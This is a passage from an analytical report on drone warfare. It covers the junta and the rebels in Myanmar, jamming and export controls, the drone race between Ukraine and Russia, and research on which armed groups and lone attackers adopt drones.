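The effect showed in Bhamo, a town in Kachin State, in the north. The Kachin Independence Army, another long-established ethnic force, attacked with its allies in December 2024 and soon took the airport. Junta drones with thermal and night-vision cameras then made it much harder for the attackers to move, and the advance slowed sharply.

By the summer of 2025 the junta was retaking towns in Shan and Karenni states. The Star's *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025), based on interviews with six rebel fighters and three analysts, attributes this recovery to conscription as well as a larger drone fleet. Arnold estimates that as many as 70,000 new conscripts, or more, took part in these offensives. Airstrikes had also risen, from 197 in the first five months of 2023 to 1,134 in the same months of 2025. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how many of those towns the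 junta would have retaken without drones.

The junta's gains from drones came with great harm to civilians. ACLED recorded 191 people killed in military drone strikes by July 2025, and at least 158 of them were civilians. The true proportion of civilians may be lower, because Su Mon Thant's interviews suggest that drones had killed many more resistance fighters than local media reported.

### Jammers and export limits

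The junta bought drones, which it had lacked, but to regain the advantage it also had to stop the rebels from using theirs. It did this partly by jamming them. It had bought some jammers between 2021 and 2023, but too few to make much difference. From 2024 it distributed better Russian and Chinese models in bulk. By mid-2025 almost every major base had jammers, with a range of up to a kilometre, and most resistance drones could not switch to a frequency the jammers did not block.

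Jamming can harm people nearby. In November 2023, a jammer cut the link to an armed resistance drone over the border town of Muse, and the drone crashed into a monastery, destroying it and injuring a novice monk. Su Mon Thant cites such accidents as another reason resistance groups cut back on drones.

The junta also tried to cut the resistance's supply of drones. In September 2024 its deputy home minister asked China to curb the flow, and on 1 December new Chinese export controls took effect on goods with both civilian and military uses. An expert told ACLED that a farm drone that had cost about $3,000 in 2023 now cost around $6,250. China's closure of some border crossings and the fall in Myanmar's currency had also pushed up prices. Su Mon Thant later said that the cost of a drone that a group builds itself had risen from $500 to $6,000, and that the resistance could no longer even buy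 batteries.

Abuza gave DW a less bleak account, saying that China had slowed resistance buyers but not stopped them. They were buying parts instead of whole drones, searching electronics malls in southern China and looking to other countries. The controls still helped the junta, because it could buy openly from China, which was restricting its enemies.

In January 2024 ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance and five or six by the military, DW reports. In February 2025 the military had more than the resistance for the first time, with nearly 50 against fewer than 40.

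Export controls cannot have started the decline in the resistance's strikes, which began in early 2024, because the controls took effect only that December. Part of the early fall probably reflects a lull in the war. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar*, an analysis of ACLED data by a Burmese news organisation, found that armed clashes declined after China intervened in early 2024, especially in northern Shan State. Excluding strikes during battles may also exaggerate the fall. Jamming and higher prices better explain why the resistance did not regain its lead when fighting picked up again.

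Jamming did not make a base safe either. Resistance fighters besieged the military's last base in Falam, a town in the western state of Chin, and took it with small arms, even though the military kept its jammers on and bombed continuously from jets.

### Which rebels could adapt

The same jammers affected resistance groups very differently. One small group in Sagaing told ACLED that it went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. A group that cannot replace seven drones has few chances to test what works against a jammer. The Kachin Independence Army had enough money and technology to work around the jamming, although its difficulties in Bhamo suggest that this only kept it competitive.

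For *Adaptation and Innovation*, Nyein Nyein Thant Aung found 129 Facebook pages for drone units, 69 of them for units in Sagaing. A page is weak evidence that a unit was active, and none of the pages were for units in Kachin, Rakhine or northern Shan, where the large ethnic armies fight. But the count suggests that Sagaing's drones were spread among many separate groups. According to *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*, a briefing from the Centre on Armed Groups, this decentralisation encouraged new tactics but made larger operations harder to coordinate.

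The Karenni unit under 3D was also new, but it went on flying in nearly every battle its group fought, so being new was not itself the problem. By July 2025 it was struggling too, and 3D told DW that Chinese controls had made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more drones. According to Arnold, even the better-organised rebels had not adopted fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot block.

### The war in 2026

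The junta has kept its lead in the number of strikes. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* attributes 40 drone strike events to the junta and 12 to the People's Defence Forces, as of 25 February 2026. According to Kannan, the count began on 1 January, and 26 of the junta's 40 events hit civilian targets such as displacement camps, hospitals and schools. The count includes no strikes by the large ethnic armies, so it probably understates the resistance's total.

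The junta has carried out more strikes but still does not control the air near the ground. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) judged in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that the military had reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it, and events since then support them. On 23 June 2026 resistance fighters hit a transport helicopter with FPV drones as it prepared to take off in Magway Region. The Midgard OSINT Review (2026), in *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*, identifies a pattern of such attacks in three regions since 2024, but has low confidence in each claim of damage. These attacks matter because the junta supplies its isolated garrisons by helicopter and is not replacing the ageing fleet. In September the resistance also used drones against Tada-U, an airport where the military bases jets.

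At least one ethnic army has begun jamming the junta's drones in return. In March 2025, Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung reported that the opposition had almost no jammers except those it had captured. By September 2026 the Arakan Army, one of the three forces behind Operation 1027, was using electronic warfare to bring down junta drones around a besieged air defence base in Magway, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Some were large cargo drones carrying food and ammunition to the trapped garrison.

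The junta is still borrowing from its opponents as well. On 7 November 2026 it began attacking with FPV drones south of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, where Karen-led forces had long used them. Resistance officials called this a new tactic in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026), though the army had already used small FPV drones in southern Shan State in March 2024. By the resistance's account, newly conscripted troops had suffered heavy losses south of Myawaddy, and the junta had stopped using artillery because Thailand had warned about stray shells. If that is right, the army turned to FPV drones for much the same reason as the rebels had in 2021, because it could not use heavier weapons.

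## What happened when Ukraine and Russia both adopted cheap drones?

Myanmar's rebels led in drones for about three years before the junta copied and overtook them. In Ukraine, the weaker side was a state. When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had fewer soldiers and less artillery, but it had a software industry, factories, volunteers and foreign backers. According to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, Ukraine spends about 40% of its economic output on its military and Russia spends 7.5%, but Ukraine's military spending is still less than half of Russia's.

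### From a hobby to an industry

FPV drones cost $300 to $400 each and partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. One described a childhood hobby that had become a main way of destroying infantry and equipment. This person's shop-bought camera drones, once modified, could fly about five times as far out as the standard model.

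The army then built an organisation around such people, though at first it had no formal job of drone operator. By late 2024 its brigades had their own drone companies, and Ukraine had also created the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Molloy calls the world's first separate military branch for drones. The number of drone manufacturers grew from seven in 2022 to more than 500 in 2025. The government mostly buys drones rather than building them, and private firms make about 90% of the FPV models.

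Sources agree that Ukraine made only a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 and millions in 2025. But their 2025 figures differ, partly because they don't all count the same types of drone. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) and *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press) both give totals that include types other than FPVs.

| Source | Ukrainian output in 2025 | What the figure covers |
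|---|---|---|
| Just Security | about 3 million | FPV drones |
| Molloy | 4.5 million | FPV drones |
| Horowitz and colleagues | about 4 million | all robotic and autonomous systems |
| Euromaidan Press | at least 4 million | all military drones |

Molloy's figure of 4.5 million FPV drones is higher than Horowitz and colleagues' figure for all drones, so at least one figure is wrong. Three million FPV drones fits better with the other totals and with Molloy's own estimate that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year. Her 4.5 million may include other types of drone, or it may be a target. On either figure, output rose several hundredfold in three years.

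Three million FPV drones cost roughly $1 billion. Ukraine could afford that with help, but still could not supply every unit. Euromaidan Press cites an October 2025 estimate that a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. The defence ministry wanted $120 billion for the whole war effort in 2026, half of it from allies.

### Design changes in weeks

Jamming made quick redesign as important as volume. When a crew's drones start losing their signal, the crew tells the engineers who work alongside it, and they send back a modified version within weeks. Russian forces then adjust their jammers, and the process starts again. CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective* also puts these design cycles at weeks rather than years. One of Molloy's interviewees said a single year of FPV use had brought new circuit boards, software and radio frequencies.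 Drones now use a much wider range of frequencies, so protecting the same stretch of front takes many more jammers.

The arrangement has inefficiencies. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before flying them. This shows the brigades' skill, but presumably also means that many drones leave the factory unready for current conditions. Units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives. Skilled people are also scarce. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 technical vacancies.

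Ukraine has also reduced its dependence on Chinese parts, though by how much is unclear. According to Horowitz and colleagues, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but only around 38% did by 2025. Just Security reports that almost 89% of Ukrainian producers still depend on them. Both figures can be right, because a firm that buys only its motors from China still depends on China. Some of the other 62% of drones probably contain Chinese parts too. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian firms supplied 70% of the communication systems used to control the drones, but only 25% of flight controllers for FPV drones and 14% of electric motors.

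### Rubicon and the fibre-optic drone

Russia's front-line drone effort also began with volunteers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* describes Russian crews that had different equipment and trained with different volunteer organisations, with some flying drones on top of official duties as infantry or medics. In June 2024 one volunteer project complained that production was decent but that the equipment, training and technical support in Russian units were "hobbling", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling*.

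Two months later Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, which combined research, procurement, training and combat in one organisation. The Kyiv Independent describes Rubicon as the ministry's attempt to replicate a volunteer group, and says it has since absorbed several actual volunteer groups, at least informally. Kulish (2026), in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit*, attributes its flexibility to front-line experience, small workshops and generous state funding. Russia had therefore copied some of Ukraine's way of organising as well as its weapons.

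Rubicon first proved itself in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukrainian troops had partly occupied since 2024. Its crews attacked the main Ukrainian supply route with fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot and so have no radio link to jam. Rob Lee, a military analyst and former US Marine officer, told RFE/RL that Rubicon was a key reason Russia recovered nearly all of the region in February and March 2025. Russia had taken the lead in this technology. By late 2025, 30–50% of the FPV drones in some Russian units were fibre-optic, compared with about 15% in Ukraine's forces.

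During 2025 Rubicon spread these methods along the front. Its crews hunted Ukrainian pilots, supply vehicles, and the antennas that kept Ukrainian drone units online. *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (Kirichenko, 2025) explains that this pushed Ukrainian crews back from the front and let Russian crews move forward. Rubicon published 31 strike videos in January 2025 and 2,246 in November. The Kyiv Independent could not verify them all, and some of the growth may reflect a bigger publicity effort, but Ukrainian soldiers described the same change.

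The organisation grew just as fast. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), a standard detachment grew from 149 authorised personnel in early 2025 to 474, and the whole centre grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Ordinary Russian formations also expanded their drone use. According to the institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), one Russian army's plan in the summer of 2025 allotted 560 drones a day, 111 of them fibre-optic, to a single group of 293 people.

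Ukraine's General Staff said in April 2026 that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies Russia made about 4 million in 2025, which is probably more than Ukraine made. The 7 million figure is weak evidence of what Russia went on to produce, because it is one army's report of its enemy's plan and Ukraine was asking allies for money at the time.

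### How the lead changed hands

Ukraine led at first. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, says in *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (RUSI, 2025) that Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units were highly effective while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. Kirichenko thinks the balance was already shifting towards Russia by the end of 2024. A year later, the Kyiv Independent wrote that Ukraine had effectively lost its advantage.

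How far Russia got ahead, if at all, is less certain. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, Lee says Russia closed the gap in 2025 but never surpassed Ukraine. Kirichenko, despite the title of his piece, wrote that the drone war had not shifted decisively. Rubicon helped Russian troops take most of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, but they did not break through.

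By mid-2026, analysts judged that Ukraine had regained the lead. In June, Horowitz and colleagues argued that the large-scale use of drones had been a key driver of Ukraine's recent gains, including about 200 square kilometres retaken in five days in February. In July, *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) also linked the change in momentum to Ukraine's drones at all ranges. Ukrainian forces were hitting depots, command posts and air defences far behind the front. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russian forces had moved supplies from 60–80 kilometres behind the line to 100 kilometres or more.

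Russia's own expansion caused part of the reversal. As Rubicon grew, it lowered its entry standards and weakened regular brigades by taking their drone teams. Ukraine had weakened its brigades in the same way when it expanded its best drone units. Russia also struggled to find pilots. Putiata said that a campaign to recruit students reached only 16% of its target in four months. The Kyiv Independent says educated young Russians are reluctant to join because of the conditions at the front and the risk of ending up in the assault infantry. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026), a critique from the Jamestown Foundation, argues more generally that Russia can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating.

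Other causes came from outside both armies. Russian troops lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, while Ukraine kept it. Lee called this game-changing because Russia has no equivalent. The price of a 50-kilometre spool of optical fibre also rose from about $300 to $2,500, several times the price of an ordinary FPV drone. Both sides buy most of their fibre from China, but the increase hurt Russia more because it used more fibre-optic drones.

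Ukraine still had the advantage at the end of 2026. RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published on 18 November, describes improving prospects for Ukraine at the front but growing damage in the rear and uncertain funding. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said on 6 December that Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026 and Ukraine had retaken more than 1,200. Ukraine had lost about 3,400 square kilometres in 2025. These figures come from *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*, published by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. The article also repeats his claim of 15 Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one.

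Independent mappers support the general picture for the autumn. *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* (Axe, 2026) cites one mapper who found a net Russian gain of about 16 square kilometres since August, and a group that found a net Russian loss of about 260 square kilometres over three months. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the eastern Donbas region had run its course. But Ukraine took no ground in the last week of November, and Russia captured some north of Kharkiv.

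Russia's drones remain dangerous. On 1 December a fibre-optic FPV drone flew over the centre of Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, where some districts now face FPV attacks almost every day. A Ukrainian air-defence officer told Kulish that the latest surge followed Rubicon's arrival across the border, and that Ukrainian jammers could not yet reliably block the new frequencies of its radio-controlled drones. *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (Hyatt, 2026) reported in November that Ukraine had hit a Rubicon base in occupied Berdiansk, 107 kilometres behind the front. *Russian Rubicon Bases Struck in Berdiansk* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported a second large strike on the unit's bases there in early December.

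Long-range drones have gone through a similar cycle. Russia bought the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, and learned to mass-produce it for at least $35,000 each. Ukrainian firms responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,300. The Ukrainian air force said its defences as a whole stopped 94% of the 1,567 drones in a May 2026 attack. Russia now also uses jet-powered models. Drapatyi said Ukraine shoots down 80% of these and called the remaining 20% a "bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance.

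### Do drones cause 70% of casualties?

Drones are often said to cause about 70% of casualties in this war. Recent estimates are mostly higher. Kirichenko attributes around three-quarters of Russian casualties in the year to December 2025 to Ukrainian drones. The Kyiv Independent gives around 80% of all battlefield casualties, and Horowitz and colleagues give 75–85% of casualties in the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones can attack almost anything that moves. None of these sources explains who counted the casualties or how.

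Molloy cites an assessment that small drones account for 60–70% of Russian equipment damaged or destroyed and, separately, for about 80% of casualties. The popular claim that drones cause 70% of casualties may come from someone applying the equipment figure to people, but this is a guess.

The estimates are also shares of different totals. Drones' share of casualties in the kill zone should be higher than their share of all casualties, because most small-drone attacks happen there. Any tally that relies on video will overstate drones' share relative to mines and shells, because drones film their own attacks. But drones also find targets for other weapons, so some artillery deaths depend on them too. Molloy reports that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. It seems safe to say that drones cause most casualties at the front, but there is little evidence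 for an exact percentage.

Even an exact figure for the share of casualties caused by drones would not measure uplift, which depends on what the same soldiers could have done without drones. If an army runs out of shells, drones will account for a larger share of the casualties it inflicts, even if it inflicts fewer than before.

### The weaker side or the bigger producer?

On one reading, Ukraine gained more because it was weaker. It often lacked the shells it would otherwise have used, while Russia usually had them, so each drone helped Ukraine more, at least while shells were short. This explains why Ukraine adopted FPV drones so eagerly and led in the early years. It also helps explain how Ukraine's smaller army has almost stopped Russia's in 2026.

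Ukraine made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025 but still lost about 3,400 square kilometres of territory that year. Drones left it much better off than having none, but they did not give it a lasting advantage over Russia, which had them too. Although Ukraine was weaker than Russia, it had engineers to redesign drones every few weeks, a government that could place huge orders, and allies to help pay for them. Britain alone promised at least 120,000 drones for 2026. A 2016 forecast that only rich states would benefit from drones looks wrong about Ukraine, though less wrong if we count its backers' wealth.

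On the other reading, cheap drones helped whoever could make and use them by the million. A $400 drone seldom survives its first attack, so an army needs a constant supply of them, along with pilots, repairs and new designs. This reading better explains Russia's recovery in 2025. It also explains why the war produced no important independent drone militias. Volunteers and small workshops did well on both sides, but they did so as suppliers to a state or as units in its army.

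Large orders can also make drones harder for others to get. Late in 2025, according to the analyst Kateryna Bondar, other buyers of Chinese drone equipment were waiting behind Russian orders that stretched to May 2026. A wait like that could ground a whole unit in Myanmar, where a resistance group might be trying to get two drones in three months. The Russian group with an allotment of 560 a day would have planned to use more drones in a day than such a group could buy in a year.

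Russia entered 2026 with plans for more drones and more drone troops but then lost the lead, so scale does not explain the change. Russia was short of good pilots and satellite internet, and making more drones could not supply either. Ukraine's advantage also came partly from technology it had not built, including Starlink and the Hornet, an American-designed drone that reaches supply roads far behind the front. Each side seems to have needed a large drone industry to stay in the contest, while skilled people, communications and quick redesign had more influence on who was ahead at a given time.

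## What separates the armed groups that gained from those that did not?

Islamic State, Myanmar's rebels and the armies in Ukraine are famous for their drones because drones mattered in their wars. That makes them a poor sample for finding out what a group needs to benefit from drones. The most successful of them had workshops, money and people who could modify aircraft, but groups that never flew a drone, or got little from the few they flew, may have had those things too. Testing whether these resources made the difference requires a list of armed groups compiled without regard to drones.

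### A study of 998 groups

Chávez and Swed, two researchers at Texas Tech University, used a public database of terrorist attacks to list 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. They recorded each group's characteristics and whether it used drones, then looked for the characteristics that predicted drone use.

Ties to other armed groups best predicted whether a group took up drones. Earlier research had suggested that drone users were mostly jihadists with Iranian backing and territory in the Middle East, and Iranian sponsorship did make adoption more likely. Groups that attacked more intensively and groups in the drug trade were also more likely to adopt drones.

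Few groups had adopted drones by 2019. In *Off the Shelf*, Chávez and Swed (2020) count 40 groups in a separate dataset of drone incidents since 1994, which includes failed attempts. If all 40 were among the 998 groups, about 4% would have adopted drones. This rate is rough because the two datasets don't cover exactly the same years. Only three of the 40 had military-grade drones, and Iran backed all three: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, who control much of Yemen.

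The finding about ties has more than one possible explanation. Allies can supply drones, instructions or trainers, but strong groups also attract allies, so a group's ties may partly reflect its strength. The result for drug traffickers is also ambiguous because cartels use drones to scout routes and deliver contraband as well as to attack. The study explains which groups adopted drones, not which groups benefited from them.

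The period it covers, 1995 to 2019, also includes a large change in the technology. Chávez and Swed observe in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that only higher-capacity groups adopted drones until about 2013, when rapid improvements in commercial models made drones accessible to a much wider range of militants. An average over the whole period combines the years before and after this change, and some of what predicted adoption in 2005 may matter less now that a beginner can fly a shop-bought drone.

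### Owning a drone, using it once and keeping it up

Several organisations have tried to count the armed groups that use drones. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, counts groups that own drones. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) and the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) count groups that have attacked with a drone at least once.

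| Source | Number of groups | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chávez and Swed | 40 | drone incidents, including failures, 1994–2019 |
| DIIS | over 65 | known owners of drones |
| Vision of Humanity | 6, rising to 91 | at least one attack, 2018 to 2023 |
| ACLED | 469 | at least one attack in the five years to 2025 |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | 565 | at least one attack, 2018–2025 |

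The table shows far more attackers than owners, so its figures must count different things or cover different periods. The figure of 91 is probably for a single year, while 469 and 565 are running totals. Myanmar's war, with its hundreds of resistance groups, may also account for many of the attackers. Still, the increase is too large to be explained by differences in counting alone. In 2025, 58 groups attacked with a drone for the first time.

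These totals include groups that dropped one grenade and never flew again as well as groups that bomb every week. The attacks are much more concentrated. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in Africa in 2025, more than half of them by two groups based in Mali. One of them, the jihadist coalition JNIM, has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). The same article reports 16 incidents since 2014 involving ISWAP, the Islamic State affiliate around Lake Chad, only ten of them attacks. The count may miss drones flown as part of a ground assault, but it suggests that ISWAP still used drones only occasionally while JNIM was running a campaign.

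Global figures on non-state drone attacks are unsettled. The article by Horsey and colleagues places more than 90% of these attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. For the Myanmar resistance's 2,100 strikes to fit into the remaining 10%, groups in that region would need to have carried out about 19,000. That is hard to reconcile with Myanmar's third place in ACLED's world ranking.

Armed groups in Colombia had drones more than two decades before they regularly used them as weapons. The Colombian army seized nine drones from a FARC guerrilla camp in 2002, according to Chávez and Swed. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded only one drone attack in the country in 2023, then 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figures rise even faster, from none to 61 to 333. By 2025 almost all of Colombia's major armed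 groups were believed to be using armed drones. Good consumer drones had been on sale for about ten years by then, so availability alone doesn't explain the timing. Once some groups had shown that the attacks worked, their rivals probably copied them.

A group can also gain a lot in a single day. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its assault on Israel. According to Paterson and Khalil, some of them attacked surveillance equipment, which made it harder for Israeli forces to see what was happening and delayed their response. The drones mattered because thousands of fighters were crossing the border at the same time. Doctor and Walsh had already argued in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* (2021) that militants' drones mostly support ground operations, and that a group's use of them reflects its existing capabilities. Hamas's attack fits that argument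 well, although the argument has the same selection problem because its main cases were Islamic State, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

### Trainers and sponsors

Ties may matter so much because knowledge passes through them. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, considers leadership, money and territory important, but ranks the transfer of knowledge above the other outside influences on whether a group takes up a new weapon. In late 2024 Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach ISWAP's fighters to use drones, and ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack that December. Drone specialists from Lake Chad later went to the Sahel, where Dass thinks they probably helped another Islamic State affiliate attack the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, in January 2026.

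Such help also crosses ideological lines. In 2023 the Houthis, who are Shia, helped al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch obtain drones, although al-Qaeda is Sunni. Some Houthi weapons and expertise have also reached al-Shabaab in Somalia. The Houthis themselves needed training on larger fixed-wing drones, and Doctor and Walsh note that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah kept long-term advisers in Yemen to provide it.

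All these groups had access to manuals and videos, yet 13 trainers were still sent across a continent. This suggests that using drones in war takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, even though flying one is easy. In 2011 Libyan rebels bought a small surveillance drone from a Canadian company, and someone connected with the company said they "needed barely a day of training". The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable for simple scouting. Arming drones, repairing them and keeping them in the air against an enemy who jams them are harder to learn.

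State sponsorship also seems to help armed groups do more with drones. A comparative study, which Seldon summarises in *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones*, found that state-sponsored groups, especially Iran's partners, had progressed furthest and used military-grade drones for precision strikes. Groups without a sponsor were more like Mexican cartels, using shop-bought drones with improvised modifications. The study also found that terrorist groups' drone attacks were deadlier than those of cartels, which attacked civilians more often.

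Shop-bought and homemade drones can still help a group win a war if it invests in them for long enough. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024, had a drone unit that did research and trained pilots for more than ten years, according to Dass. The unit played a key role in the advance on Damascus.

Some groups lacked the contacts to start a drone programme. The U.S. Air Force's *Miniature Menace* argues that Boko Haram, ISWAP's parent organisation, never built the international network needed to import drones. That slightly overstates the case, since Boko Haram was using drones for surveillance by 2018, though it had not turned them into weapons.

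### Late starters in Pakistan

Militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan had long experience of war and plenty of weapons, but took up drones late. Patro (2026), in *Drones as a Force Multiplier in Pakistani Taliban Operations*, suggests three reasons. Roadside bombs and suicide bombers were already cheap and deadly. The land is mostly rural and open, so soldiers can see a drone coming and shoot it down. The groups also had few people with technical knowledge and no foreign fighters to bring it.

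Then they caught up quickly. Analysts suspected one Pakistani faction, the Hafiz Gul Bahadur Group, of using drones six times between July and September 2024. In Bannu district, militants carried out more than 200 attacks with commercial drones between June and November 2025. Some drones had thermal cameras for flying at night, and the militants often changed radio frequencies to avoid jamming.

The first two reasons can't account for the turnaround, because the landscape had not changed and bombs were as cheap as before. Drones had improved. Patro mainly credits Noor Wali Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, who brought a fragmented movement under more centralized control. Dass thinks closer cooperation with al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban probably helped, though Patro treats this as speculation.

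Other militants in the region were still behind in early 2026. There was limited evidence that separatists in Balochistan, in Pakistan's southwest, had used drones even for reconnaissance. Islamic State's regional branch, ISKP, had shown interest in arming drones, and channels linked to Islamic State had circulated manuals, but Patro still describes ISKP's use of drones as a future danger. This lag is hard to explain by ties alone, because ISKP belongs to the same network as ISWAP. One difference is that ISWAP received trainers. The kind of tie therefore probably matters, and visits from experienced people seem to help much more than a shared name and a manual.

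Police in Pakistan's northwest have had some success against the new attacks. There have been fewer drone attacks where militants know that officers have anti-drone guns and night-vision equipment. But the force is overstretched and does not have enough of either.

### Two theories of who can use a new weapon

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. If the innovation is expensive but fits existing routines, rich states keep their lead. If it is cheap but requires new routines, flexible organisations can overtake rich ones that are slow to change. Small drones are cheap, so the theory predicts that willingness and ability to reorganise will determine who benefits.

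Myanmar's new resistance groups armed commercial drones before the country's much richer army did, and the Pakistani Taliban began arming them after it reorganised. But many of the Myanmar groups fell behind once they faced jamming and higher prices, so money seems to matter more in a long campaign than in a first attack.

The theory is also easy to fit to the facts afterwards, because an analyst can always say that a group that adopted drones must have had the capacity. *Drone usage by militant groups* (Rossiter, 2018) avoids part of this problem by treating capacity as one of three influences, along with the setting of the conflict and the group's aims. A group with good bombs and open country around it may have the capacity to use drones but sensibly decide against them. Among states, *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that those facing territorial disputes or terrorism were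 more likely to seek drones, but that these threats did not fully explain which countries got them.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) were more sceptical about how far drones would spread. They argued that a country needs laboratories, test sites, factories and experience to build advanced drones, and organisation and infrastructure to use them. They tested this on surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such drones. France spent almost 15 years trying to develop a surveillance drone before it gave up and bought an American one.

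From this they concluded in The Diplomat that "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would deploy drones that could change the global distribution of military power. They doubted that armed groups had much use for simpler drones, because mortars and car bombs gave better value.

This forecast was wrong mainly about small commercial drones. Gilli and Gilli assumed that effective drones would come from a defence industry, but consumer electronics firms had already solved many of the design problems and were selling drones to anyone. The forecast also proved wrong for some middle-sized powers. In 2016 Turkey could not match a 20-year-old American design, yet Vision of Humanity now describes it as a major arms exporter that sells drones to many countries. The price advantage of older weapons has also narrowed. Doctor and Walsh cite estimates of $15,000 or less for the larger drones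 that hit Saudi oil facilities in 2019, and $13,000 to $20,000 for a suicide car bomb. The comparison leaves out training and the size of the explosion, but drones were no longer an obvious waste of a militant group's money.

Other parts of the argument have held up well. Gilli and Gilli distinguished warfare, the systematic use of force to affect battles, from scattered strikes. They compared counting a country's drones while ignoring its infrastructure to counting its trains while ignoring its railway lines. In Ukraine, it took two states with large industries to keep millions of drones flowing to the front. Most of the 469 groups in ACLED's total may have drones but very little infrastructure to support them. Gilli and Gilli also expected cheap countermeasures to make drones less effective, as jammers later did in Myanmar.

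Their claim was also narrower than a general dismissal of drones, since a rebel army can capture a town with drones without altering the global balance of power. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues returned to the larger claim in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), after some commentators had called drones a "magic bullet" in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Lone attackers

Lone attackers are the hardest test of the idea that unskilled people gain most, because they have no organisation to make up for what they lack. Their interest in drones began long before the technology was ready. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who wanted to fly drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. He had described his plan to agents posing as al-Qaeda members. An aeronautics expert later called part of the idea "kind of a joke", because such model aircraft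 needed a long runway, carried little and were unstable in flight.

Chávez and Swed point out that commercial drones have since removed all three obstacles. If flying had been the main problem, individuals should then have started to carry out successful attacks. Paterson and Khalil find that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years, so cheap drones seem to have encouraged more people to try. But none of the lone plotters they list killed anyone with a drone. The police reached most of them first, including a person who planned to blow up a Nashville power station in 2024.

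The plotters who got further had weapons or military experience as well as drones. In 2018 defectors from Venezuela's military set off two armed drones near President Nicolás Maduro, who survived. In November 2025 Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland who had 20 kilograms of explosive material, homemade guns and a bomb mounted on a drone. Because the arrests stopped the group, we don't know whether the device would have worked.

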